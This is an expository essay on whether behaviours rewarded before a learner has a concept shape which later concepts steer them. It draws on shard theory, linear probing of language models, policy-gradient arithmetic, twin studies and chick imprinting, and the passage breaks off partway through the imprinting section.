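# Shaping behaviour before concepts exist, and whether later concepts inherit it

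## Behaviours, concepts and values in a learning system

Pre-conceptual shaping means rewarding a learning system for a behaviour before it has the concept the trainer has in mind. Parents do this when they praise a one-year-old for handing back a toy, long before the child has any idea of fairness. AI developers can do it too, because a neural network starts with random internal settings that represent next to nothing, yet training can shape its behaviour from the start. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about whether this early shaping matters in the long run. The question is difficult partly because acting in a certain way, having a concept and valuing something are hard to distinguish in a real network, even though they are easy to distinguish in theory.

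### How these systems learn

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, a reward follows some of its actions, and a learning rule changes the weights so that the computations behind those actions become more likely to run again in similar circumstances. Many computations run before any given reward, and credit assignment determines which of them are strengthened. This process can be crude. *Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme on how rewards give rise to values, suggests that the rule in a baby's brain might amount to strengthening whatever was active over the last thirty seconds but not just before. Such a rule strengthens random twitches along with useful movements. Over many rewards, the useful movements mostly become stronger than the twitches, because the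 twitches do not reliably lead to reward.

Self-supervised prediction needs no reward. The network receives part of the data, such as the start of a sentence or the left half of an image, and predicts the rest. The learning rule then changes the weights to reduce the error. In text, every word provides a correction, so the signal is far denser than reward. *Shard Theory* argues that reward alone is too sparse to make a randomly initialised network competent in a complicated environment. Prediction builds a world model, the part of the system that predicts what it will observe, together with the concepts it uses to do so.

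Language models go through both kinds of learning, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of general text, and midtraining continues this on a final, selected portion of text. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, through example conversations and rewards for good answers. Most concepts are therefore in place before the rewards begin. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers seven model families, reports that the internal structure corresponding to moral categories already exists after pretraining and that post-training rewires it. Shaping a language model's behaviour before it has concepts would therefore need an unusual schedule, such as mixing value-laden text into pretraining from the start.

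### Tendencies, concepts and values

A behavioural tendency is a disposition to act in a certain way given certain inputs, whether or not the system represents what the action achieves. A concept is an internal representation of a kind of thing or situation that the system uses across many contexts to predict and act. A concept is motivationally central when it guides choices, including new plans, in many contexts, not only those where it earned reward. Here, to value something is to have a motivationally central concept of it. Shard theorists use a looser unit, the shard, which is a set of context-triggered influences on decisions that grew from similar past rewards. A shard can be as simple as a reflex, or it can draw on a rich world model and make plans, so having shards does not imply that a system values anything.

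A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees has only a behavioural tendency. The metal strip inside it represents the temperature in a weak sense, but it operates a single switch and is not used to predict anything. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating stays off however cold the rest of the room gets.

A reflex that fires at a shiny patch is a harder case because it is learned and can grow. *Shard Theory* describes a similar reflex in a baby, who reaches for a bright red disk in the middle of its visual field because such disks have tended to be lollipops. If crying happens to bring red disks nearer, reward strengthens the crying too, and the baby begins to look as though it wants lollipops. So far it has only a chain of shallow heuristics, rules that tie a surface cue to an action without consulting any represented outcome. An observer couldn't discover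 this in a nursery where every red disk is a lollipop, but could if there were also a red button, because the baby would reach for that too.

Suppose next that a rat has always reached its food by turning left, and someone blocks the passage. If the rat takes a detour for which it has never been rewarded, the habit of turning left cannot explain the detour. Assuming the experimenter has ruled out smell, something in the rat represents where the food is and guides its movements. The rat is using a concept in a new plan, which is a good part of motivational centrality. One detour does not establish the rest, because the representation might play no role outside the maze.

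Intuition helps least with language models. A model can have detailed statistics about the word "harm" and the words that appear near it, yet be unable to recognise a harm that nobody has described in those words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports something similar in OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developers publish copies, called checkpoints, from many points in training. After 1,000 training steps, a simple classifier could tell from the network's internal activity whether a sentence contained a morally loaded verb, such as "betrayed" rather than "greeted". It took longer when the moral difference lay in the situation and the words themselves were mild. Giving the last loaf to a hungry stranger differs morally from giving it to a wealthy one, for example, but neither adjective is a moral word. The classifier reached the same standard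 on such pairs only at about step 5,000, with runs ranging from 4,000 to 7,000.

### Testing whether a concept exists yet

The classifier in that experiment is a linear probe, the standard tool for such questions. Researchers record a network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and train a separate, very simple model to predict some property from a weighted sum of them. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain the property in a form that is easy to extract.

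This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a probe can succeed by memorising which words go with which labels. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, control for this by giving each word an arbitrary label and subtracting the probe's score on those labels from its score on the real ones. Some distinctions are readable even from random weights, so *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also runs its probes at step 0, before any training. Vocabulary can still affect the results. Reblitz-Richardson probed four properties, and the order in which they became decodable exactly matched their ranking by how well word counts alone could separate the examples. A report that a concept "appeared at step 1,000" may therefore reflect the wording of the test sentences rather than when the model learned the concept.

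Probes can also miss a concept that the network stores in a more tangled form. The results depend heavily on which concept the researcher asks about. The distinction between moral and neutral is easy to recover, but when *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to recover people's graded judgments along ten moral dimensions, the best model's activations accounted for at most 26% of the variation across them, and 34% on the dimension of care and harm. Researchers can't say whether a model has "the concept of harm" until they specify how fine-grained a concept they mean.

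Generalisation to new cases is a better test, provided they share no surface cues with the old ones. Reblitz-Richardson sorted the mild-word sentences into four types of construction, trained the probe on three and tested it on the fourth. On the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only word counts. At step 0 the probe scored 55%, close to guessing, and its score levelled off at around 82% by step 9,000. This is reasonable evidence that the network came to encode something about moral situations, and it shows roughly when this happened, though for only one small model.

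A model can fail the same test in its behaviour even when it contains the relevant information. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model ranked hazardous medical cases above benign ones in 98% of pairs, while the model's written answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. Judging by the answers alone, a researcher would have concluded that the model lacked the concept. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found on all eight of its tasks that a probe could extract the right answer before the model could produce it, but warns that the probe may itself have learned part of the mapping.

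Interventions test directly whether a network uses a concept. Researchers alter the activations along the direction that seems to encode the concept and check whether the output changes. If it does not, the reason can be hard to determine. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes edits to a highly decodable representation that did not reliably steer behaviour, which could mean that the network does not use the representation or that the edits missed the part it does use. A successful intervention can also mislead. With a flexible enough mapping between network and hypothesis, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) got over 80% success on networks with random weights, and could "find" the algorithm for a language task in models too small to perform the task. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) add in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* that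 correcting a wrong answer by editing along a direction does not show that the unedited network ever uses that direction.

No single test can establish that a network has a concept. A sensible standard would require a probe with controls, success on cases without shared cues, and an intervention that works on the trained network but not on an untrained one. Even these tests seldom identify a precise moment when the concept appears. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features tied to particular words gradually becoming more general over pretraining. Wang and colleagues measured when prediction error becomes especially sensitive to the directions that encode a property. This sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller of their two models, and for 9 of 12 in the larger. The period "before the concept exists" therefore has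 no sharp end, and during it the learning rule may already be acting on something that no probe can decode well.

### Absent, unconnected, connected

A system may fail to act on a consideration because it lacks the relevant concept. Reward can still shape behaviour at this point, but only by strengthening responses to what the network does represent. *Shard Theory* points out that no shard can respond to a concept that the network doesn't represent anywhere.

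A model may also have a concept without acting on it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan et al., 2026) studied three language models acting as agents, one step at a time, in a small grid maze and a simulated web shop. In the maze, a probe of the models' activations usually identified the best move, even when it was a detour around a known obstacle. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the agent chose a worse one. The reverse happened in under 2%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect, but pushing them along a direction learned from natural differences in value shifted the agents' preferences more dependably and raised one model's shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452.

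A concept that seems unconnected to a behaviour may still be linked to it, but too weakly for the link to show. In an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, the correct answer *Z* is 0 or 1, equally often, and a network gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of *Z* − 2. Option 1 then scores −2 or −1, so the network always picks option 0 and is wrong half the time. Its scores still reveal the right answer in every case, so information about *Z* reaches the output without ever changing the choice. Such partial use may well be normal. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) decomposed the activations of seven models into components and found that about 7% of them, by weight, kept the predictions nearly intact, whereas their method retained 73% when the aim was to reconstruct the activations themselves.

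Finally, the concept may exist and be connected to the behaviour. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found two distinct directions in the activations of three chat models, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether the model refuses it. Shifting activations along the refusal direction produced refusals without changing the models' answers about whether the request could cause harm. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction changed those answers and also produced refusals. This suggests that the concept of harmfulness is separable from the tendency to refuse but can influence it. Whether harmfulness is central to these models' motivation remains open, since refusing requests is one context among many.

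Inheritance is the step in which a newly learned concept becomes connected to an existing behaviour and begins to steer it. Shard theorists usually illustrate it with a baby that comes to want juice. The question is whether a tendency that reward built before the concept existed affects which later concepts connect to it. If it does, can the concept that inherits the behaviour become motivationally central, or does it steer only the old behaviour in the old situations?

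Sceptics have two main replies. The first is that later training overwrites early shaping, so the order of events leaves no trace in the finished system. Overwriting removes the earlier tendency, unlike masking, which can look identical from outside but leaves the tendency able to return. The second reply is that early shaping may last but can leave behind only a shallow heuristic.

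## The shard-theory argument, premise by premise

Shard theory began as an account of how people come to have values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published its main statement in September 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice of their essay, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. That person already knows what a friend is, but the argument about early shaping comes from the essay's main example, a baby who has hardly any concepts yet.

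### The baby and the juice pouch

Suppose the genome builds a circuit that releases reward when a hungry baby's taste buds detect sugar. The circuit contains nothing about juice or pouches. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it, and the reward strengthens whatever computations led to the sip. After enough sips she has reflexes with sensory triggers, such as moving her arm towards a pouch in the middle of her visual field. Her brain doesn't yet register whether there is a pouch behind her, so reward can't teach her to act differently when there is one.

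Meanwhile, her brain is learning to predict its own sensory input. At first it predicts that the next moment will look like the last one. Then it learns to anticipate how the scene shifts when her head moves, and eventually it keeps track of objects she can no longer see. This is her first world model. Suppose it now represents a juice pouch behind her, and she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, and the old reflex makes her grab it and drink. The reward strengthens the grabbing again, along with the tendency to turn round when her world model places juice behind her. After many repetitions, she turns because her world model represents juice there, even though she can't see it.

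Planning develops last, after the baby's brain has learned to predict the results of its own movements, which gives it most of what a planner needs. A rule such as "if this movement will bring a juice pouch into view, make it" often leads to sugar, so reward strengthens it. From many such rules, the baby acquires a crude ability to choose between predicted outcomes. Meanwhile, other shards have been developing, perhaps one for the company of friendly adults. Pope and Turner describe the choice between plans as a kind of bidding, in which the juice shard favours plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice.

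The juice shard doesn't favour plans that only activate the sugar circuit. The baby never thought about that circuit when making decisions, so reward couldn't reinforce such thoughts. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most adults who learn that an electrode could stimulate their reward centres don't want one. An adult with a good world model predicts that they would drink less juice with the electrode, so the juice shard makes them less likely to choose it.

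Pope and Turner acknowledge that their proposed mechanism is speculative, and they tested none of it on infants. *Shard Theory*, a later comparison with psychology and neuroscience, likens the theory's emphasis on context to conditioning, the process by which animals learn to respond to cues that precede reward. It also objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local than the theory suggests. For instance, a child who hears that juice rots teeth might come to want it less even though it tastes as good as ever.

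### Five premises

To get from the baby to a general claim about early shaping, one needs five premises:

1. Reward can strengthen a behaviour before the learner has the matching concept.
2. A concept that forms later can connect to that behaviour.
3. The early behaviour influences which concept connects.
4. The connection survives further learning.
5. The connected concept works as a value and not only as a new trigger for an old reflex.

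Pope and Turner don't set the argument out this way, and they are more committed to some parts of it than others. They state that reward can act before a concept exists, and that concepts later connect to what reward has built. The grasping reflex illustrates the first claim, and turning round illustrates the second. It is less clear how long reward acts before the concepts form. *Broad Picture of Human Values* includes a reader's recap of the theory, in which people learn the world model and the heuristics jointly, so the reflexes may form only shortly before the concepts.

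The claim that early behaviour influences which concept connects is largely a reader's reconstruction. The closest thing to it in the essay is a conjecture that the order in which the brain learns its abstractions tends to make people care about certain objects in the real world. That conjecture is about the order in which concepts form. A child represents juice long before she represents brain circuits, so when reward arrives, it can strengthen her juice concept without competition from a concept of a reward circuit. This could all be true even if her first reflexes had no effect on the outcome. The premise needs the further claim that a behaviour older than either concept makes one of them more likely to connect.

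Pope and Turner argue that values survive once they guide planning, because a person then acts to protect them. For example, an adult would refuse a pill that made her slightly more comfortable with murder, because she foresees that taking it would lead to more murder. This reasonably explains why a reflective person resists changes to what she cares about, but it doesn't apply to a baby with a grasping reflex, who can't foresee how she will change. The example doesn't show whether later training overwrites the early tendency during the many years of learning between infancy and adulthood.

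Shard theory's proponents also state that the juice shard comes to work as a value, since it steers plans towards a represented outcome. But in comments under *The heritability of human values*, a critique by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, a defender of the theory estimates that most shards are "optimizers" only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. If that is right, the juice shard of a planning adult is unusually sophisticated, and it would be a mistake to assume that every rewarded reflex grows into something like it.

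*Social agency* raises a more basic objection to the final stage. It doubts that people build a general planning ability out of rules for moving their limbs. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose picture of the brain is a major source for shard theory, had described ordering a cake as a foresighted plan, made with a learned world model. *Social agency* suspects that Byrnes simply has a socially learned association between being hungry and ordering cake. If so, a child's plans may come more from the people around her than from the reflexes she started with.

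### What early reward cannot do alone

Pope and Turner severely limit their own argument. They reason that most human values seem to be about things in the world, and so must depend on the state of the world model, which takes time to learn. They infer that lasting values do not form until a child has a first version of that model, and that babies have no recognisable values at all.

This means that, according to the theory, praising a one-year-old for handing back a toy produces a habit of handing back toys. That rules out the simplest account of early shaping, in which the praise creates a little fairness that later grows. If all reward stopped on the day the child acquired a concept of fairness, she would have both the habit and the concept, but the theory gives no reason to expect the two to connect.

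The juice story follows the same pattern. The reward that ties "there is juice behind me" to turning round arrives after the baby can represent juice behind her. Her earlier rewards trained the reflex that completes the sequence. Without that reflex, she would turn round, see a pouch and do nothing, so there would be no sip for credit assignment to work back from. The early rewards therefore have a causal role, but only through a later reward that builds on the reflex.

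We can't learn from human childhood what would happen without that later reward, because the sugar circuit stays active for life. An adult who likes juice has had thousands of rewarded sips since infancy, and any of them might explain the liking. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Pope stressed that the brain's reward circuitry supervises our thinking throughout life, whereas language models usually get their rewards only in post-training.

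### A strong and a weak reading

Early behaviour could "influence" a later connection in two senses. In the strong sense, early behaviour selects the concept that ends up steering the behaviour, so changing the training a learner receives before it has the relevant concepts can change which concept that is, even if the world and the rewards it meets afterwards stay the same. In the weak sense, the later world and rewards alone determine the concept, and early behaviour only reduces the number of later rewards needed to reach it.

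Suppose a baby girl has only had juice by grabbing pouches she could see, and a baby boy has only had it when he smiled and an adult then held the straw to his lips. From their second year they live in the same household, with pouches on the table and adults who sometimes offer them. If the strong reading is right, the boy may grow up mainly wanting adults to be pleased with him, with the juice as a pleasant extra, while the girl wants the juice. If the weak reading is right, both will want juice for as long as it tastes sweet, though the girl may start wanting it sooner.

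Early behaviour can have this effect indirectly, by determining what the learner experiences next. A baby who grabs at everything learns different lessons from one who waits to be fed, even in the same house. This would still count as selection under the definition above, since the same world has produced a different result. This route is less mysterious than a reflex acting on a concept directly. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to give learners whose early behaviour differed identical later experiences.

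The difference between the readings also disappears if learning stops soon enough. A head start that would have vanished after a million more rewards decides the outcome when training ends after a thousand. If early shaping only saves time, a developer can skip it and reward the behaviour once the concept is in place, losing only some efficiency. Early shaping can achieve something that later reward can't only if the strong reading is true. Turner has since applied the theory to machines in a proposal for training an AI to value diamonds, part of the *Shard Theory* series of essays. In that proposal, the choice between candidate concepts becomes pressing.

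The juice story fits both readings. It describes how a reflex and a concept come together, but doesn't show whether a different concept would have taken over if the reflex had been different. The conjecture about the order of abstractions also fits both. If people reliably end up caring about the same kinds of object, the reason could be that later life teaches everyone the same thing, or that all babies start with similar reflexes.

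### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

The argument requires a period in which the learner lacks the concept. Pope and Turner establish this period for humans by assuming that the circuits in most of the brain, including the cortex, start out largely random at the local level and learn what they do. Turner argues that the genome can wire a circuit to the taste nerves because it determines where those nerves run. It can't wire fear to the concept of death in the same way, because learning determines which neurons will encode death, and they will probably differ from person to person. Turner adds that the brains of people blind from birth divide up their functions very differently. A circuit hard-wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss that concept in their brains, and if caring about others depended on that circuit, they would lose whatever it contributed.

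In *The heritability of human values* (2022), Miller attacks the assumption. He regards shard theory as a relatively "Blank Slate" view, in which the genome specifies a few crude rewards and upbringing determines the rest. He counters with findings from behaviour genetics, which compares relatives, especially identical and non-identical twins, to estimate heritability. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. A 2015 meta-analysis he cites covered 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable too.

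Miller adds that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of prosocial behaviour increased between the ages of two and seven. He argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience did everything afterwards. He also cites brain-imaging studies that find genetic influence on the structure of the whole cortex, including the parts that supposedly start out random.

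The main reply is that a trait can be heritable without the genome containing anything like a specification of it. The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter gives two examples. Having two legs is innate, yet the number of legs has low heritability because most of the differences between people come from accidents. Miller and his colleagues showed that how people use their mobile phones is significantly heritable, though nobody thinks evolution prepared a concept of the text message.

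Turner gave a similar answer to another reader who raised twin studies. He expects mathematical skill to be heritable but doubts that the genome hard-codes any mathematics. Genes could instead set how learning works in the brain regions that usually end up doing mathematics, or alter the statistics of how neurons first connect to their neighbours. Engineers make comparable choices when they pick a learning rate or the spread of a network's random starting weights. These choices affect what the network learns and how well, without putting any concept into it. Pope expects genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, which is almost exactly Miller's average.

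Byrnes makes a similar point about the cortex in the comments under *The heritability of human values*. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, has a lot of structure before training. Each layer feeds into the next, and the network processes nearby pixels together, but it still has to learn what a dog looks like. He thinks the genome likewise fixes the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which biases each part towards certain kinds of pattern without supplying the patterns themselves.

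He also has an explanation for the rise with age. Suppose Alice was born with a reward system that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but grew up without hearing any. She will not be an authoritarian child, but by adulthood she will have met more people and read more books, and is much more likely to have come across the ideas and taken to them. Genes that act through reward can therefore show their effects late, and some may change the reward system itself, as happens at puberty.

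Miller doubted that limits on wiring matter much. Jumping spiders have secondary eyes that face backwards and detect predators, and he thought this encoded a fear of death well enough without a circuit that locates the concept. He argued that the genome only has to guide development, in the kind of environment the species can count on, towards an animal that avoids dying. He added that our inability to imagine how it would do this for an abstract fear is no evidence that it can't. Turner largely accepted the point about development. He replied that evolution can select genomes that grow into minds which tend to favour their own group, but it can't specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death.

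The disagreement is narrower than the charge of blank-slatism suggests, and heritability figures can't resolve it. Heritability is a ratio of variances, so a hard-wired fear and a learned one could produce the same figure. Turner doesn't think the mechanism depends on the from-scratch assumption, though he would put less weight on the theory's account of people if the assumption were false. He has also become less confident in it. In 2022 he put a single-digit percentage on the chance that the genome directly accesses several interesting mental events. He raised that to 30% in October 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a training method that steers what a network learns into chosen parts of it. If engineers can do this roughly, the genome might be able to as well. The question about the genome doesn't affect the argument for artificial networks with random starting weights,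 since nobody has put concepts into them.

Behaviour genetics poses a more direct problem for the strong reading. In the 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, the environment that siblings share, including their parents and upbringing, typically had negligible effects. Miller also reports that stable genes usually explain the stability of traits across life better than lasting effects of early experience do. Parents differ in what they praise and punish in small children. If those early rewards selected the concepts that later drive behaviour, children from the same home should resemble each other as adults more than their genes alone would explain. The story about Alice also fits the strong reading poorly. It defends learning from scratch by assuming that her reward system will eventually lead her to values that suit her, whatever happened in her childhood, which is close to the weak reading.

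This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Twin studies measure differences within the sampled populations, so they provide little evidence about experiences that nearly every child has, such as finding that juice is sweet. Siblings with the same parents can also still receive different rewards. Average heritability is 0.49 and the shared home contributes a negligible amount, so about half of the variation comes from measurement error and experiences that siblings don't share. Those experiences could include an accident of one baby's early rewards, but a twin study can't isolate its effect.

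## How a concept can take over a behaviour that came first

The second premise is that a later concept can connect to an existing behaviour. This depends on reward making the connection, so it helps to work out which connections a real learning rule can strengthen.

### What reward can strengthen

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the basic policy-gradient method, and versions of it are used to train language models. A policy is a system's way of choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. REINFORCE changes the system's weights to increase the average reward.

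The average reward is the sum, over all possible actions, of each action's probability times the reward it brings. To see how a small change in a weight *w* would affect this sum, one could multiply the slope of each probability by the matching reward and add up the results. The learner can't do this directly, because it only sees the reward for the action it took. However, the slope of π equals π times the slope of log π. This turns the sum into an average over actions, each counted as often as the policy takes it, and the learner can estimate that average simply by acting. After each action, it changes *w* by

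Δw = η × (G − b) × ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂w

Here η is the step size, *G* is the reward and *b* is a baseline, such as the reward the learner could have expected anyway. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines *G* as the sum of all rewards from that moment on, with later ones counting for less. Turning round can therefore get credit for a sip that comes several seconds later. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged but often makes the updates less noisy, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. Williams called the last term the eligibility. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it attributes the reward to the weights that produced the action.

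In the juice story, suppose the baby turns round with probability *p*, and that the logistic function gives *p* by converting a score, *wx* + *c*, into a number between 0 and 1. Here *x* is the activation of "juice behind me", *w* is the strength of its link to turning, and *c* stands for everything else that might make her turn. The eligibility of *w* is then (1 − *p*)*x* when she turns and −*px* when she doesn't.

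Reward can't attach a behaviour to a concept she doesn't have, because both expressions contain *x*. If nothing in her brain represents juice behind her, *x* is 0 and so is the update to *w*, however large the reward. The reward can still increase *c*, but that only makes her turn round more often in general.

The same holds for a concept that exists but is inactive at the time. Reward can also help to build a concept, because in a network with several layers the rule also adjusts the weights that feed into *x*. But that adjustment is proportional to *w*, so if *x* and *w* are both zero, reward changes neither the feature nor its link. Something else, such as learning to predict, has to activate the feature first.

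Concepts usually form gradually, and the rule implies that a half-formed one can already start to connect to behaviour. If *x* is 0.1, the update to *w* is a tenth of its full size. Its effect on the score is a hundredth, because the score multiplies *w* by *x* again, so behaviour would change almost not at all. But if prediction later strengthens the feature until *x* reaches 1, whatever link reward has built will have its full effect. A connection could therefore begin before either the baby's behaviour or a probe gave much sign of the concept.

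The brain may not use REINFORCE, and shard theory doesn't depend on it. A cruder rule that strengthens whatever was recently active also can't strengthen a concept that doesn't exist yet, since that concept was not active.

### What the old reflex contributes

Now suppose the baby's world model does represent juice behind her, so *x* is 1. In this case she turns round 20% of the time. The step size is 0.1, the baseline is 0 and a sip counts as a reward of 1. She gets a sip only if she turns and grabs the pouch, and when she does, *w* rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Otherwise *w* stays the same.

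If earlier rewards have trained her grabbing reflex to succeed 90% of the time after a turn, she gets a sip on 18% of these occasions, and the expected update to *w* is 0.18 × 0.08 = 0.0144. If the reflex is untrained and succeeds only 10% of the time, she gets a sip on 2% of these occasions, and the expected update is 0.0016. The concept and the 20% chance of turning are the same in both cases, but the link grows nine times as fast in the first because the trained reflex makes turning more likely to lead to a sip.

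At these rates, a baby with a trained reflex would need about 70 occasions before she turned half the time, while a baby with an untrained reflex would need about 650. The real gap would be smaller because every sip also improves the grabbing.

A reflex also affects which links grow quickly, which goes beyond the weak reading of early influence. Suppose the boy who smiled for his juice gets it 90% of the time when he turns round and finds an adult, but his clumsy grabbing works only 10% of the time when he finds a pouch. With the other numbers unchanged, his link from "adult behind me" to turning grows by 0.0144 per occasion, and his link from "juice behind me" to turning grows by 0.0016. If the girl who grabbed her juice is good at grabbing and bad at smiling, her figures are the other way round.

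So different concepts take hold in the two children at first, even in the same home. This is weaker than the strong reading, because nothing in the arithmetic keeps the boy bad at grabbing. Once he has learned to grab, the slower link catches up, unless training stops or he grabs so rarely that he never improves. The arithmetic also doesn't show what happens when two concepts are active at the same moments and compete for the same credit. For example, if an adult always stands beside the pouch, "adult behind me" and "juice behind me" receive identical updates.

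### Experience and reuse

The indirect route, through what the learner experiences, exists because a reinforcement learning system's policy affects which situations it meets. The system collects its own data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning somebody supplies it. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a basic difference between the two.

How often the baby turns round can matter as much as the quality of the reflex. If she turned on only 1% of occasions instead of 20%, the expected update would be about 0.0009, sixteen times smaller than before, even with a perfectly good grab. A general habit of looking around would fix this, and early reward can build that habit without any concept of juice, since it can strengthen *c*. The baby also learns to predict from the same experience, so if she never turned round, she would get little evidence about what lies behind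 her and might be slow to represent it at all. Behaviour can therefore affect whether a concept forms, as well as how quickly it connects.

A third possibility is that a later concept reuses features that an earlier behaviour had already built. Suppose a baby has a feature that responds to pouch-shaped patches and is linked to reaching with strength 2. If her later representation of a juice pouch activates that feature at quarter strength, thinking of juice adds 0.5 to the score for reaching. That would raise a 20% chance of reaching to about 29% with no further reward. The concept would then inherit the behaviour without the later reward that the juice story always requires to make the connection. This depends on the two representations overlapping, and the overlap could just as well make her reach at the wrong times.

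In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) measured how much an earlier concept helps with a later one. They showed short sequences of icons to two versions of a network. In each sequence, an actor, such as a person or a suitcase, moved towards one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the network had to predict where the actor would go next. Animate actors went to the same object as before, while inanimate ones repeated their earlier path.

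One version received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate, with no indication of what the labels meant. The other had no labels but could in principle have worked out the distinction from the actors' behaviour. With 320 training examples, the version with labels reached perfect accuracy after 100 passes through the data, while the other was at about 80% after 1,000. In a harder task with actors that neither had seen in training, the version with labels was perfect after a few passes and the other reached only 65%.

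This experiment is good evidence that having one concept can make another much easier to learn. It tested only concept learning, since neither network received rewards or chose actions. The researchers also supplied the early concept ready-made, so the experiment doesn't show that a feature built by rewarding a behaviour would be as useful.

### Imprinting in chicks

Newly hatched chicks are a natural example of a learned representation taking control of an earlier behaviour. In filial imprinting, a young bird becomes attached to an object, usually its mother, by being exposed to it in its first few days. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews the two-process theory, which divides imprinting into an inborn tendency to approach certain kinds of things and a learning process that picks out one of them.

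The inborn tendency is broad, and its trigger is fairly crude. Chicks raised in the dark will approach a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed ancestor of the domestic chicken, mainly because of the arrangement of features on its head and neck. They will also approach a stuffed duck, or even a polecat, which eats chicks. At this stage the chick doesn't need to know its mother or any other individual.

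Learning then narrows the behaviour. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, illuminated red box is enough to give chicks a preference for it that lasts at least two days. Chicks take longer to learn to recognise an individual, but after four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, they prefer it to another with similar plumage. Removing the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a small region of the forebrain, beforehand abolishes this ability. The inborn tendency survives such damage better. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes experiments in which damage to the IMM largely eliminated learned preferences for artificial objects but only partly removed the preference for a stuffed fowl. So the old behaviour and the new representation seem to rely on at least partly different mechanisms, and something has to connect them.

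One neural-network model in the 2019 review shows how this might work. Its first layer detects features such as size, shape and colour, the second recognises objects, and the third controls approach. A direct path from the first layer to the third produces the inborn tendency to approach. A link strengthens only when the units at both ends are active together. If the direct path has already made the chick approach an object, the approach unit is active when a recognition unit responds to that object. The link between them can then strengthen, and recognition can take over the behaviour. As with the policy gradient, the link does not strengthen if the recognition unit is inactive.

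The model reproduces many findings about chicks' behaviour, but recordings from the IMM fit this kind of learning less well. McCabe notes that the neurons' responses to the familiar object rise, fall and rise again over the day after training, whereas simple strengthening would produce a steady increase.

Chicks also show how behaviour determines experience. After about 15 minutes with an object, they go through a phase of preferring a slightly different one. In one experiment described in McCabe's 2019 review, chicks could press a pedal to see either the colour they had trained with or a new one. After 15 minutes of training they chose the new colour, and after an hour they chose the familiar one. In a farmyard, this phase might lead a chick to look at its mother from several sides. Other experiments suggest that chicks treat views seen in quick succession as belonging together, so moving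 around its mother could help a chick form a single representation of her.

The pedal experiment is also evidence that a learned representation can motivate more than the original behaviour. Chicks approach things from the start, but here they performed a new action, pressing a pedal, to see a particular colour. In ducklings, the representation can even be abstract. After about half an hour with a pair of objects of the same shape, ducklings preferred a new pair of matching shapes to a new pair of different ones. Neither new pair contained the old objects, so a memory of their particular shapes could not explain the choice. Ducklings don't need a concept of how objects relate in order to follow them, but such a relation had come to guide what they followed.

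Imprinting differs from the juice story in two important ways. The chick's tendency to approach is inborn, so imprinting doesn't show that a concept can take over a behaviour trained by reward. The learning also needs no reward beyond exposure to the object, though warmth and contact may help in nature. Imprinting supports the premise that later representations can connect to older behaviours, but leaves open whether policy gradients produce the same result.

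### When a second object replaces the first

In early experiments that McCabe describes, chicks spent time with a green or a blue ball and then with the other one. They initially had a strong preference for the first ball, but long exposure to the second reversed it. Researchers later found that the first preference could return after three days of isolation, so the second attachment had partly masked the first without removing it. This happened whichever of two objects came first, so the chicks weren't just forgetting both and reverting to an inborn favourite.

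Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, tracked chicks continuously for six days. In one experiment, the chicks spent a day with one object on a screen and two days with another, then had three days to choose between them. On average, they spent 63% of their time near the second object, but 18 of the 31 chicks had no significant preference.

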